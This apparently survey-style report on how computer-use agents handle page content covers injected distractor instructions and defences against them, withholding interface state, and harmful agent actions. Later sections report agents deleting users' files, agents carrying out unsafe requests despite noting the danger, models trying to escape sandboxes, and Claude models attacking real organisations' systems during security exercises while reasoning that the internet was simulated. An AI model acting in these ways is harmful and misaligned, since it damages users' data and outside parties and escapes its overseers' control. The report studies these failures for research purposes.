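Agents resisted distractors less often when the distractors seemed relevant. In a task about recovering lost edits to a website, all three versions of the distractor requested that the agent save a list of installed software. One presented this as a general policy, another mentioned troubleshooting the website, and the third claimed that the list would help restore the lost edits. Across the benchmark, MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of the general distractors, 68% of those that matched the surroundings and 50% of those that matched the task. Agents also carried out the distractor 9 to 19 percentage points more often when useful information appeared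 nearby than when the distractor appeared alone.

### Blocking everything unexpected

Software that filters out suspicious instructions tends to remove the useful ones too. Mavali and colleagues tested six defences designed to stop attackers from planting instructions. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4 mini, from a single run with each defence:

| Defence | Tasks completed | Runs in which the agent carried out the distractor |
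|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 65% |
| SIC, which rewrites text to remove instructions | 1% | 3% |
| RUP, which adds reminders of the user's instruction | 30% | 15% |
| Task Shield, which checks text against the user's task | 33% | 7% |

SIC almost eliminated the distractors, but it deleted the cues along with them, so the agent could hardly complete anything. Task Shield did much better here, but with MiniMax-M2.7 it cut completed tasks from 36% to 5%. It relies on the agent's own model to judge what is relevant, so it works only if that model judges well. (Telling a model to disregard part of its context has difficulties of its own, which bear on when to withhold the interface.)

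A bank's transfer page can also mix instructions that help with the user's task and instructions that don't. A note beside the form might read "Enter the account number without spaces", and a banner above it might read "Set up a savings goal". Neither instruction comes from the user, but the transfer may fail if the agent ignores the note, while following the banner creates a savings goal the user didn't ask for.

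### Following a remembered procedure instead of the screen

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and pay too little attention to the screen. *Are We There Yet?* followed eight blind people who used an agent in their everyday work for three weeks, giving it 1,258 commands in desktop programs such as Word and Excel. GPT-5 failed to complete 597 of them, and in 102 of those (17.1%) it followed a procedure it had learned instead of the interface on the screen. When a user asked it to insert a comment in Word, it went to the Review tab, as Microsoft's documentation advises, although the option was under Home in that window. It also tried procedures from Word in OneNote, where some of them don't work.

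GPT-5 also chose a common default that didn't match the command in 11.4% of its failures. When asked for custom page margins, for example, agents sometimes selected "Normal" or "Narrow" instead of opening the dialog where they could enter the numbers. A failed run could fall into several categories, so these percentages may overlap.

Across all five models, learned procedures contributed to 9.6% of failures. GPT-5 was the most successful model but made this mistake on 8.1% of all commands, compared with an average of 4.6% for the other four. It may have learned more procedures and relied on them more, or the weaker models may have failed in other ways before a learned procedure could cause an error.

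Developers sometimes give agents notes on how an application works, and these notes can cause the same problem. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) points out that earlier research often assumed such notes were usable, although they can be unreliable when the interface changes.

Fixing one of these faults could make the other worse. An agent trained to give less weight to what it observes might ignore more coupons, but it would also be more likely to look for the comment button under the wrong tab. An agent should take its goal from the user's request and use the current screen to work out how to reach it.

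### Using content without obeying it

Text on a page may be worded as an instruction to the agent. The site's owner, another customer or an attacker could have written it, and the agent often can't tell which, but it can know that the text didn't come from the user. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document about how the model should behave, lists the "principals" Claude should help as Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and the end users, so a web page is not a principal.

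An agent can learn from text it doesn't have to obey, for example by treating an instruction as a fact about what its author wants. If the bank wants account numbers entered without spaces, its form probably rejects spaces, and the agent needs to know that to make the transfer. But if the bank wants customers to set up savings goals, that is irrelevant to a transfer to Robert. The agent can't tell from the wording whether an instruction is relevant, because useful cues are often phrased as commands too.

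The user can also authorize the agent to follow some of the instructions on a page. If a user says "install this program by following its README file", the agent should carry out the installation steps in that file. That permission doesn't cover an instruction in the same file to change email settings.

Some researchers try to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. A language model turns each token into a vector before processing it. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of all tokens labelled as data, so that they differ from those of instructions. This could help a model recognise that a sentence came from a web page and not from the user. But the note about account numbers and the banner about savings would both be labelled as data, so the model would still have to work out which one matters for the task.

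A better test than relevance is whether the user's task requires the action, since relevance can be hard to judge, as it was with the most closely matched distractors. If the agent can finish the transfer without setting up a savings goal, it should ignore the banner. If the page won't continue until the agent accepts a higher card limit, that step may be necessary, but the user asked only for a transfer, so the agent should ask the user before accepting it.

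## When to withhold the interface from the agent

Withholding means keeping some or all of the interface state out of the model's input for a given request. Withholding the bank's page prevents the model from following the savings banner, but also from finding the Amount field. If a user has the transfer page open and asks for a birthday poem, the model needs nothing from the page, and including it would send the user's balance to the company that runs the model.

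### Four separate switches

A harness can limit the page's influence in four ways, which prevent different things.

| Switch | At the bank | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one channel | The model gets the accessibility tree but no screenshot | Errors and delays that come from that channel | The banner's text may still arrive through the tree |
| Hide the interface | The model gets only the conversation | Influence from the page, and disclosure of its content | The agent can't tell which amount the user means |
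| Tell the model to disregard it | A prompt tells the model to ignore the page unless the request needs it | Some unwanted uses of the page | The content is still in the input, so the model may use it anyway |
| Remove the power to act | The model can read the page but can't click or type | Unwanted changes to the user's data | The model can still misread the page or disclose what is on it |

Only removing a channel and hiding the interface count as withholding. Hiding the current page leaves earlier screenshots in the conversation and notes in the agent's memory in place, so keeping the balance out of the input requires removing those too. An agent that can no longer see the page should normally lose the ability to click on it, since otherwise it may click from memory.

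### A rule for deciding

The rule in this subsection is our own reasoning, and no study discussed here tests it. The harness should supply the interface state when its expected help exceeds its cost plus the risk that it misleads the model:

p · H > C + q · M

Here p is the probability that the request depends on the page, and H is what the user gains from the page if it does. C is the loss from supplying the page, including time, money and privacy. The page misleads the model with probability q, and M is the loss when that happens. The table applies the rule to three requests, with invented figures in seconds of the user's time.

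| Request | Expected help (p · H) | Cost (C) | Expected harm (q · M) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Raise the amount to 40" | 0.99 × 120 = 119 | 5 | 0.01 × 600 = 6 | Supply |
| "Write a birthday poem for Robert" | 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 | 5 | 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 | Withhold |
| "Make this shorter" | 0.4 × 30 = 12 | 5 | 0.1 × 60 = 6 | Supply, barely |

The main risk with "raise the amount to 40" is that the agent changes the wrong thing. The harness can reduce that risk by letting the agent read the page and fill in the form but not press Send until the user confirms. This lowers M and leaves the expected help almost unchanged.

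The agent can write the poem without seeing the page, but it might need the page for a slightly different request. If the user wants a birthday message that fits in the transfer's reference field, the agent has to know how many characters the field accepts. Whether to withhold the page therefore depends on the request as well as the site.

"Make this shorter" could refer to the message in the payment form or to a poem the agent has just written. If p were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the expected help would fall to 9 seconds and the rule would favour withholding. Nobody can estimate p that precisely, so a better option is to supply only a small part of the page, such as its title and any text the user has selected. If the user has selected the payment message, "this" almost certainly means that message, and the balance stays out of the input. If nothing is selected, the agent can shorten the poem,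 which is easy to undo, or ask which text the user means.

Measuring privacy in seconds is crude. Someone who would never share a medical record to save a minute should instead set a fixed limit that the harness checks before applying the rule.

### What happens when a channel is removed

Removing the screenshot can hurt an agent's performance even when the text contains all the task's content. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four inexpensive models as participants in psychology experiments run through a web browser. The models normally received a screenshot and a text list of the page's controls at each step. The researchers repeated four of the experiments without the screenshots.

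Scores fell by 53% for judging which way a cloud of dots was moving and by 43% for recognising pictures. They also fell by 49% for spotting phishing emails, although the emails were available as text. Scores for moral dilemmas, which were also available as text, fell by 31%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

Fernandez and colleagues suggest that the agents use screenshots to find their way around the page as well as to read it. The dot experiment supports this. A single screenshot doesn't show which way the dots are moving, so the agents had little to read there, yet their scores fell the most. The score combines finishing the experiment, accuracy and human-like patterns of response, so the drop doesn't show which of these got worse.

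In Minecraft, most systems did better with text in place of screenshots. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on eight stages of the game, from gathering wood to fighting a dragon, and scored them by the average percentage of checkpoints reached. For this comparison, the game paused until the model responded.

| System | Screenshots, keyboard and mouse | Text, keyboard and mouse | Text, with tool calls for actions |
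|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.0 | 42.2 | 70.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 21.4 | 45.1 | 45.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15.8 | 27.7 | 75.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.4 | 38.6 | 81.0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 did about equally well with screenshots alone or text alone, and scored 55.8 with screenshots plus a text readout of the player's position, health, inventory and targeted block. It apparently got information from the pictures that the text didn't contain. The other three models also improved with the readout added to the screenshots, but they did better still with text alone. The pictures may have distracted them, or the text version may have described more of the surroundings than the readout did.

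Each system played each stage only once per setting, so even fairly large differences could be partly luck. GPT-6 Astra also ended all its screenshot runs on these stages itself, with most of the time left, so its low score partly reflects stopping early.

The last column shows that the value of an observation depends on the actions available. When agents read the interface as text, replacing the keyboard and mouse with tool calls such as "mine this block" raised the scores of three systems by 28 to 48 points. When they worked from screenshots, the same change moved scores by less than 9 points in either direction, because the agent still had to locate its targets by pixel coordinates. A bank agent that loses the accessibility tree may likewise lose the identifiers it needs to select the Amount field reliably.

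### When more detail helps

On office software, the better text channel depends on the model. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, compared accessibility trees with full HTML on 330 tasks in ServiceNow, a workplace platform. The tasks included filling in forms, ordering items and sorting lists. These are the success rates for some of the models, each with a high reasoning setting where it had one:

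| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.8% | 73.3% | +17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | +14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5% | 56.7% | +11.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.7% | 38.8% | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.4% | 27.6% | −18.8 |

For GPT-5.1, the HTML version was also about eight times as long as the tree, at roughly 57,000 tokens per step compared with 6,700. More reasoning made the extra detail more useful; at a low reasoning setting, GPT-5.1 gained only 8.8 points from HTML.

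The best choice also varied by task. With HTML rather than the shorter tree, GPT-5.1 completed about 29 more of the 60 list-filtering tasks and 22 more of the 60 sorting tasks, but about 6 fewer of the 50 form-filling tasks. The small gpt-oss-20b completed about 37 fewer of the 90 ordering tasks with HTML. A bank transfer requires filling in a form, so the shorter tree might suit it better even with a strong model, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better on forms with HTML.

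The HTML in this experiment included layout information, such as which element lies in front of another. Enomoto and colleagues found that, with this HTML, the stronger models made fewer clicks on elements blocked by others, such as buttons that a tree lists even though they are behind an open dialog. With the longer HTML input, gpt-oss-20b more often chose identifiers that didn't exist on the page. The researchers didn't test HTML without the layout information, so they can't be sure that this information caused the improvement.

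Harnesses also withhold information when they drop earlier observations to save tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash with little reasoning completed 28.5% of the tasks when given only the current tree and 39.4% when also given the previous four. Agents with more history tended to repeat their last action less often. Sending only the changes between pages used about a third as many tokens as sending nine full earlier observations, and it usually still gave better results than sending no history.

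### The delay that a tree adds

An extra channel can slow the agent down. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) found that generating an accessibility tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, with the longest times for programs with many elements, such as the LibreOffice suite. The tree could also add thousands of tokens to every later call to the model.

They ran one task in each of nine programs with an agent that used GPT-4.1. Three of the tasks show how much the effect varied:

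| Program | Steps with screenshots | With a tree added | With a tree and numbered marks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 14 | 50 | 10 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| GIMP (image editing) | 49 | 17 | 12 |

The two runs at 50 steps had reached the agent's limit. With one task per program, these differences could easily be due to chance, so they don't establish which channel suits which program.

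The delay also makes stale state more likely, because the page has up to 26 more seconds to change before the model starts to read it. On a page that changes often, a faster but less complete observation may be safer.

### StateAct: stored data first, the screen when necessary

*StateAct*, the system that checks stored data before it lets an agent finish, also keeps the screen away from its main agent. It works as follows:

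1. The main agent uses a command line, Python and a file editor. It has no mouse and no live view of the screen. It starts by finding where a program keeps its data, for example in a calendar database.
2. If it finds no file, database or page structure to work with, it hands that part of the task to a second agent that uses screenshots and clicks. It does the same for actions that exist only on screen, such as dragging an object. A third agent handles websites through the page's structure.
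3. Each of these helpers starts with a fresh context and returns a short report, so its screenshots don't fill the main agent's input.
4. When the main agent declares the task finished, a separate checker receives the user's instruction and access to the machine, but not the main agent's account of its work. It inspects the saved result and can send the main agent back up to three times.

The researchers tested it with Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long desktop tasks. The main agent called the screenshot agent on 28 of them.

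| Version | Tasks completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model with screenshots alone | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Command line only | 15.7% | 45.9% |
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| StateAct without the final check | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| StateAct with screen control in the main agent and no screenshot agent | 18.5% | 51.3% |

StateAct cost about $7.80 per task, compared with about $72 for screenshots alone. The command line alone did worse than screenshots alone, so hiding the screen altogether doesn't explain the improvement, though the command-line version also had no helpers and no final check. The last row suggests that it's better to keep screen work out of the main agent's context, but that version also lacked the specialist that normally does the screen work, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

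The advantage nearly disappeared on OSWorld-Verified, which has shorter tasks, where StateAct completed 78.4% and the usual harness 77.3%.

The checker is good at finding results that are missing or incomplete. In one run, the agent had imported 14 calendar events, but the calendar had saved only eight, although the Downloads folder held a complete copy. The checker looked in the calendar and rejected the result. It does much worse when the agent has saved the wrong value, because it often reads the source material the same way the agent did. The checker passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results it received.

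An agent on a bank's website usually has only the page to work from, so it can't start with the stored data. StateAct's main agent also doesn't see what the user sees, which is a problem if the user says "raise the amount" while looking at a form. The system completed none of the benchmark's tasks that require interaction with a person, and its harness never prompts the agent to ask the user anything.

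### Telling the model to disregard context

Prompting the model to ignore the page is much easier than adding a new harness, but the page stays in the model's input. In the defence tests described earlier, GPT-5.4 mini carried out far fewer distractors when it was reminded of the user's instruction, but it still carried out some.

Such a prompt can also stop a model from using context that would have helped. Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VAGUEBENCH* with agents that do chores in a simulated home. Each of the 1,303 tasks had a full instruction and a shorter one that left out details the agent didn't need. For example, "take the cup from the fridge" might become "take the cup". Annotators checked that the shorter version still had only one reasonable meaning.

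The researchers then added a prompt with three rules. The agent should focus on the target object and its desired final state, avoid assuming details that the instruction didn't give, and ignore other information unless the task required it. They tested the prompt on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

| Prompt | Success, full instruction | Success, short instruction | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.5% | 28.4% | 34.7% |
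| With the three rules | 40.0% | About 35.5% | 11.3% |

The rules raised success on short instructions by about 7 points and lowered it on full ones by 3.5. The relative drop from full to short instructions exaggerates the improvement because it is measured from a lower starting point. With the rules and a short instruction, success was about 18% below the original 43.5%.

Most of the context in this test was detail in the instruction rather than material on a screen, so the numbers don't carry over to a bank page. The worse results on full instructions are still a reason for caution. An agent told to ignore the page might write a better birthday poem, but it might also miss the note about entering account numbers without spaces.

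### Page sharing in current products

Current products mostly leave the choice to the user, and their defaults differ. According to Google, Gemini uses the current Chrome tab's content by default once the user has opted in. The user can stop sharing a tab at any time or turn off the setting "Share current tab by default". A separate permission, "Let Gemini browse for you", covers actions, so a user can let Gemini read the page without letting it click.

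Sharing a tab can reveal more than the visible page. If the user shares a Google Doc, Gemini may read the entire document from the user's account. Chrome also shares any tab that the user opens from a shared one.

Anthropic leaves the connection to Chrome off by default in its desktop app, and the user has to enable it for each conversation. In the browser's side panel, however, Claude can see the page and act on it, according to Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely*.

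OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, had a visibility setting for each site, which users could change from the address bar (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). When visibility was off, ChatGPT couldn't read the site's pages or create new memories from them. OpenAI's *Web Browsing Settings on ChatGPT Atlas* suggested turning visibility off on sites that handle financial, medical or other sensitive data, but noted that this didn't change the chat history.

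Atlas also separated reading from acting. The sidebar answered questions about the page, but the user had to switch to Agent mode before ChatGPT could click or navigate, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. On some sensitive sites, including banks, the agent paused to make sure the user was watching. A logged-out mode limited its access to the user's accounts.

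OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs Atlas users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The desktop app has a built-in browser, which the user opens from a chat in Work, the mode for delegated tasks, or in Codex. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT then asks the user for approval to use a website.

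Ordinary Chat seems to have had less access when Atlas closed. In *Please preserve regular Chat with live webpage context after Atlas*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user first reported that Chat could read the page open in the built-in browser. After more tests, the user corrected this, saying that Chat could access only the page's address and that reading its content still required Work mode. This is one person's experience, and OpenAI may have changed the app since.

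Users can share a page in conversation in other ways. TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs* quotes a July 30, 2026 announcement that users of the Chrome extension's Side Chat could ask about their open tabs or highlighted text. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains that Mac users can also attach the front window to a chat as an "Appshot".

A setting that covers a whole site or conversation can't suit every request. A user who hid the bank's site in Atlas kept the balance out of the birthday poem, but had to change the setting before ChatGPT could work out what "raise the amount to 40" meant. Chrome, by default, shares the bank page even when the user wants only a poem. Highlighted text and Appshots come closer to the rule above because the user chooses them for a particular question, though this takes a little extra effort each time.

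### Could the harness choose automatically?

No study discussed here tests automatic switching in ordinary dialogue, where a harness would decide before each reply whether the model needs the user's page. Enomoto and colleagues recommend choosing the channel to suit the model, its reasoning budget and the task, but they compared only fixed settings. StateAct switches channels while it works, but every request in its tests required the computer, so it was never tested on recognising a request that doesn't, such as the poem.

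TACTILE, the tool layer for desktop agents, looks first for accessibility data, then for text it can recognise on the screen, and uses the picture as a last resort. With TACTILE, OpenAI's Codex completed 50.0% of a set of Mac tasks, up from 41.1%. The gain was larger in tasks with good accessibility data (10.0 points) than in the others (5.6 points).

Liu and colleagues also compared four agents on 96 tasks, counting a task as solved if the agent succeeded without TACTILE or in either of two versions that included it. On this measure, Codex rose from 38.5% to 50.0%. They describe the result as an upper bound, because a real harness has to choose a version before the outcome is known. Counting the best of three attempts also raises the score even when the versions are equally good.

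A simple alternative would be to start each conversation without the page and give the model a function that fetches it. The model could then write the poem without calling the function and call it for "raise the amount to 40". "Make this shorter" would be harder, because a model that has just written a poem could shorten the poem without fetching the page, even if the user meant the payment message. Agents rarely asked about unclear references in the experiments described earlier, so they might not fetch the page either. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same mixture of requests with the page always present, never present and available on demand, then counting the pages it read unnecessarily and the references it got wrong.

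## Harmful actions and their causes

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel an old standing order at the bank. The agent might mistake Anna's order for Robert's and cancel it. It might find the right order and cancel it even though a note on the page shows that it pays the rent. Or it might conclude that it is on a test site, despite signs that the account is real, and cancel every order to see what happens. Each error stops at least one payment that should have continued, but a safeguard that prevents one error may not prevent the others.

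### Deleting the wrong files

Between August and November 2026, several people reported that coding agents had deleted their files. These agents mostly type commands instead of clicking, but the basic fault is the same as pressing the wrong Edit button. The agent used a name that referred to something other than what it meant.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, published on August 7, a Reddit user asked the agent to make a backup. The agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and deleted the user's own profile folder, mistaking it for the misplaced copy. The article tentatively attributes the mistake to the folder having two names. Windows writes the location as C:\Users\ followed by the user's name, while the Unix-style command line the agent was using writes it as /c/Users/ followed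 by the name. The agent apparently took the second form for a separate, temporary folder.

The story is based on the user's post. The user reported losing an "entire drive", but the command quoted in the article applies only to the profile folder, so even the extent of the damage is uncertain.

A second case, from September, involved folders that were links to other folders. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on TechRadar's reporting, gives the most detail:

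1. A developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock options. The agent was to work on copies and leave the original files alone.
2. The first ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment called the "mirror".
3. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like a folder but only points to one somewhere else, in this case to the developer's live files.
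4. While clearing out the mirror, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted what it found inside them.

It deleted about 55,550 files, of which 48,218 (87%) were live. It also damaged the project's history in Git, a system that stores earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents needed to restore the files. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, adds that the agent had written the clean-up script itself.

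TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* uses the word "allegedly" and attributes the story to a Reddit post that has since disappeared. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* takes its account from TechRadar. All four articles seem to depend on one developer's post, so their agreement doesn't make the story more certain.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a third case, in which Sebastien Guillemot wanted a script to remove the temporary files that agents leave behind. Claude Fable wrote one and started a second copy of itself to check the script for dangers. Anthropic's harness flagged the work as risky and switched to Claude Opus 5, then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was testing whether the script's deletion command could reach the home directory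 when Guillemot lost 700 gigabytes of data, including a week's work. The headline attributes the loss to a "variable collision", which usually means that two parts of a program use the same name for different values. It also suggests that the switch to a weaker model may have contributed, but a single run can't show whether Fable would have avoided the mistake.

Better information about the files would probably have prevented the first two losses. The operating system can report whether two names lead to the same folder and whether a folder is really a link. The agents apparently didn't check, or didn't act on the answer.

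### Why these reports give no rate

The number of published reports, R, depends on how many runs there are (N), the share that destroy someone's files (h), and the share of those losses that anyone makes public (r):

R = N · h · r

Ten reports in a month of an agent destroying files could reflect very different failure rates. An agent that destroys files in one of every 100,000 runs would produce ten reports from 10 million runs if one victim in ten posted about it. An agent that does so in one of every 1,000 runs, a hundred times as often, would also produce ten reports from 1 million runs if one victim in a hundred posted.

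The reports can't be used to rank products either, because a popular agent will produce more of them and journalists may prefer a story with a memorable apology, such as the agent's "Sorry, typo" in the backup case, according to the user. Users have made similar complaints about other agents, though each is also a single, unconfirmed account. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing about 240 gigabytes after moving personal folders to another drive. *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, blames the company's Antigravity agent for wiping a whole drive. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a user of the coding tool Cursor says the agent assumed that a build folder hadn't been fully cleared, then deleted far more than that folder.

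### Acting without asking whether to act

An agent can also cause harm when it has read the screen correctly. In one test, GPT-4.1 received an unclear request to transfer money, guessed the amount and the account, and sent the entire $2,350 in the user's checking account.

The test is part of BLIND-ACT, a benchmark that Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, used to study what they call blind goal-directedness. By this they mean a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of whether it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. It has 90 desktop tasks, 30 for each of three patterns. The researchers counted how often an agent set out to do the undesirable thing and how often it fully carried it out. These are the averages for nine models:

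| Pattern | Example | Set out to do it | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the context | The user asks the agent to post a file's text as a comment, and the text is a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing when the request is unclear | The user asks for "a script" that tidies the folder, there are two, and the one the agent runs deletes everything | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Pursuing a contradictory or impossible goal | The user wants to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |

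The last pattern has the lowest completion rate because nearly half of its tasks are impossible. Its 87.4% figure may be somewhat too high, since the automated judge flagged 3 of 16 sampled runs that human reviewers had cleared.

Not all the tasks with unclear requests belong under this heading. An agent that runs one of two scripts without opening either hasn't found out what the script does, so this case is closer to the deletion cases. The other two patterns contain clearer examples. When o4-mini had to open the confidential files to everyone, it wrote that this was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and then typed the insecure command. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk was "unsafe and unrealistic" but decided to try because the user had asked for it. The agent already had the relevant fact, so more information about the disk wouldn't have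 helped.

Shayegani and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt. The contextual one asked the agent not to act blindly and to consider safety, privacy, feasibility and ethics. The reflective one also asked it to pause before every step and think about whether to proceed. The table shows how often agents set out to take the undesirable action.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Contextual prompt | Reflective prompt |
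|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 52.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 83.3% | 88.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Average of all nine | 80.8% | 65.2% | 61.4% |

The size of the drop varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4's rate fell by about two-thirds with either prompt, so it could often recognise the problem when the prompt directed it to look. Qwen2.5-7B's rate hardly changed. Qwen2.5-7B carried out only 21.1% of the undesirable actions under the ordinary prompt, but Shayegani and colleagues attribute this to lack of skill, since it attempted as many as GPT-4.1.

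The researchers tried candidate tasks on several agents and dropped those that didn't reliably produce the fault, so the 80.8% figure doesn't estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary work. A benchmark built like this can compare models and prompts, but its absolute rates depend on how hard its creators looked for failures.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still have some of the same trouble. In the tests by Huang and colleagues described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually went ahead with instructions that contradicted themselves or didn't fit the screen. A related test suggests that models have improved since then, though not steadily. Anthropic gave its models simulated coding tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, a closed-off area in which software is supposed to stay. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70%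 of runs, Opus 4.8 in 35%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Mythos 5, which came after Opus 4.8, tried in 59%.

### Real systems taken for a simulation

Anthropic ran the sandbox test because its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In these exercises, a model has to find hidden information on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

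Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. It presents the incidents mainly as mistakes about state, in which the models acted on a false belief that the company called arguably reasonable. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's disposition to act as its developers intend.

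In September, Anthropic revised this account. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and had scanned about 481 million transcripts without finding others as serious. It now attributed the models' behaviour to biased reasoning, which favoured whatever let them continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. The July account had relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet simulated. Anthropic concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

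The new assessment examined three models in depth, and they went wrong in different ways.

| | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wrote about the target | Simulated | Simulated, then real near the end | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Did it investigate? | No systematic test | Yes, at length, but it drew the wrong conclusion | It hardly considered whether it had permission |
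| How the run ended | Time ran out | It recognised a real company and stopped attacking it | The target stopped responding |
| What reliably stopped it in later experiments | A plain statement that the system was live | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | A note from the operator prohibiting access |

Mythos 5's actions worried Anthropic the most. It published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable, but in the same passage it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, it mistook the scanners for scripted parts of the exercise.

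### What happened when researchers changed the evidence

To find out what caused these decisions, the researchers restarted each model from chosen points in its recorded run, changed the information available to it, and counted how often it still took the harmful step.

In replays, researchers added signs that the system was real, such as genuine security certificates, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. Adding signs that the system was fake didn't change the second rate much either.

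When the researchers added a blunter line stating that the computer was live on the public internet and not a copy, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route. In 22% of the replays, it instead looked for a simulated place to publish the package. Publishing there would have been harmless if it had found one.

A reminder of the exercise's limits also made the model stop, but less often as more turns passed. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 55% when it had taken one turn in between, and in 40% after three turns. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two models.

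In the experiments, Opus 4.7 already accepted that the target company was real, and adding a record of the company's years in business barely changed the model's rate of engaging with it (67%, compared with 69% without the record). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was harmless reading of public pages and user data. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

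The internal research model responded only weakly to evidence. Anthropic's July account had treated the model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign, but when the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of replays. It never stopped when they replaced the real company name with a fictitious one. It stopped every time when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

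Anthropic acknowledges that the model starts these replays with a long record of its own earlier misbehaviour, and that some of what it does next may simply continue that record. Comparisons between two versions of the same replay are therefore more reliable than the individual percentages.

### How biased was the reasoning?

To measure the bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation. The copies classed 79% of the results as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly treated about 1% of them that way. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, counting only results from the period when it was investigating the question.

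Bias may not explain this whole gap. The original model had read that it had no internet access, and it was right to give that statement some weight. The copies didn't see the earlier context. Security exercises often include realistic details, as Anthropic pointed out in July, so such details are only weak evidence that a target is real.

But a strong starting belief can't justify dismissing evidence indefinitely. In Bayes' rule, each new piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds:

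odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if real / probability if simulated)

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the internet is real, and then sees three independent things that are each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds become 1,000 to 99, or about 91%. A model that explains away each item separately goes back to 1 to 99 each time. Mythos 5's reasoning looked like this in places. It even treated signs of reality as proof of how elaborate the simulation was.

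The model's answers to questions also changed, and the evidence doesn't explain why. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. It acknowledged harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as private and in 13% otherwise. Tools for reading the model's internal activity showed some hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considers these inconclusive, partly because the main tool can produce made-up explanations.

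### Repeating the situation with newer models

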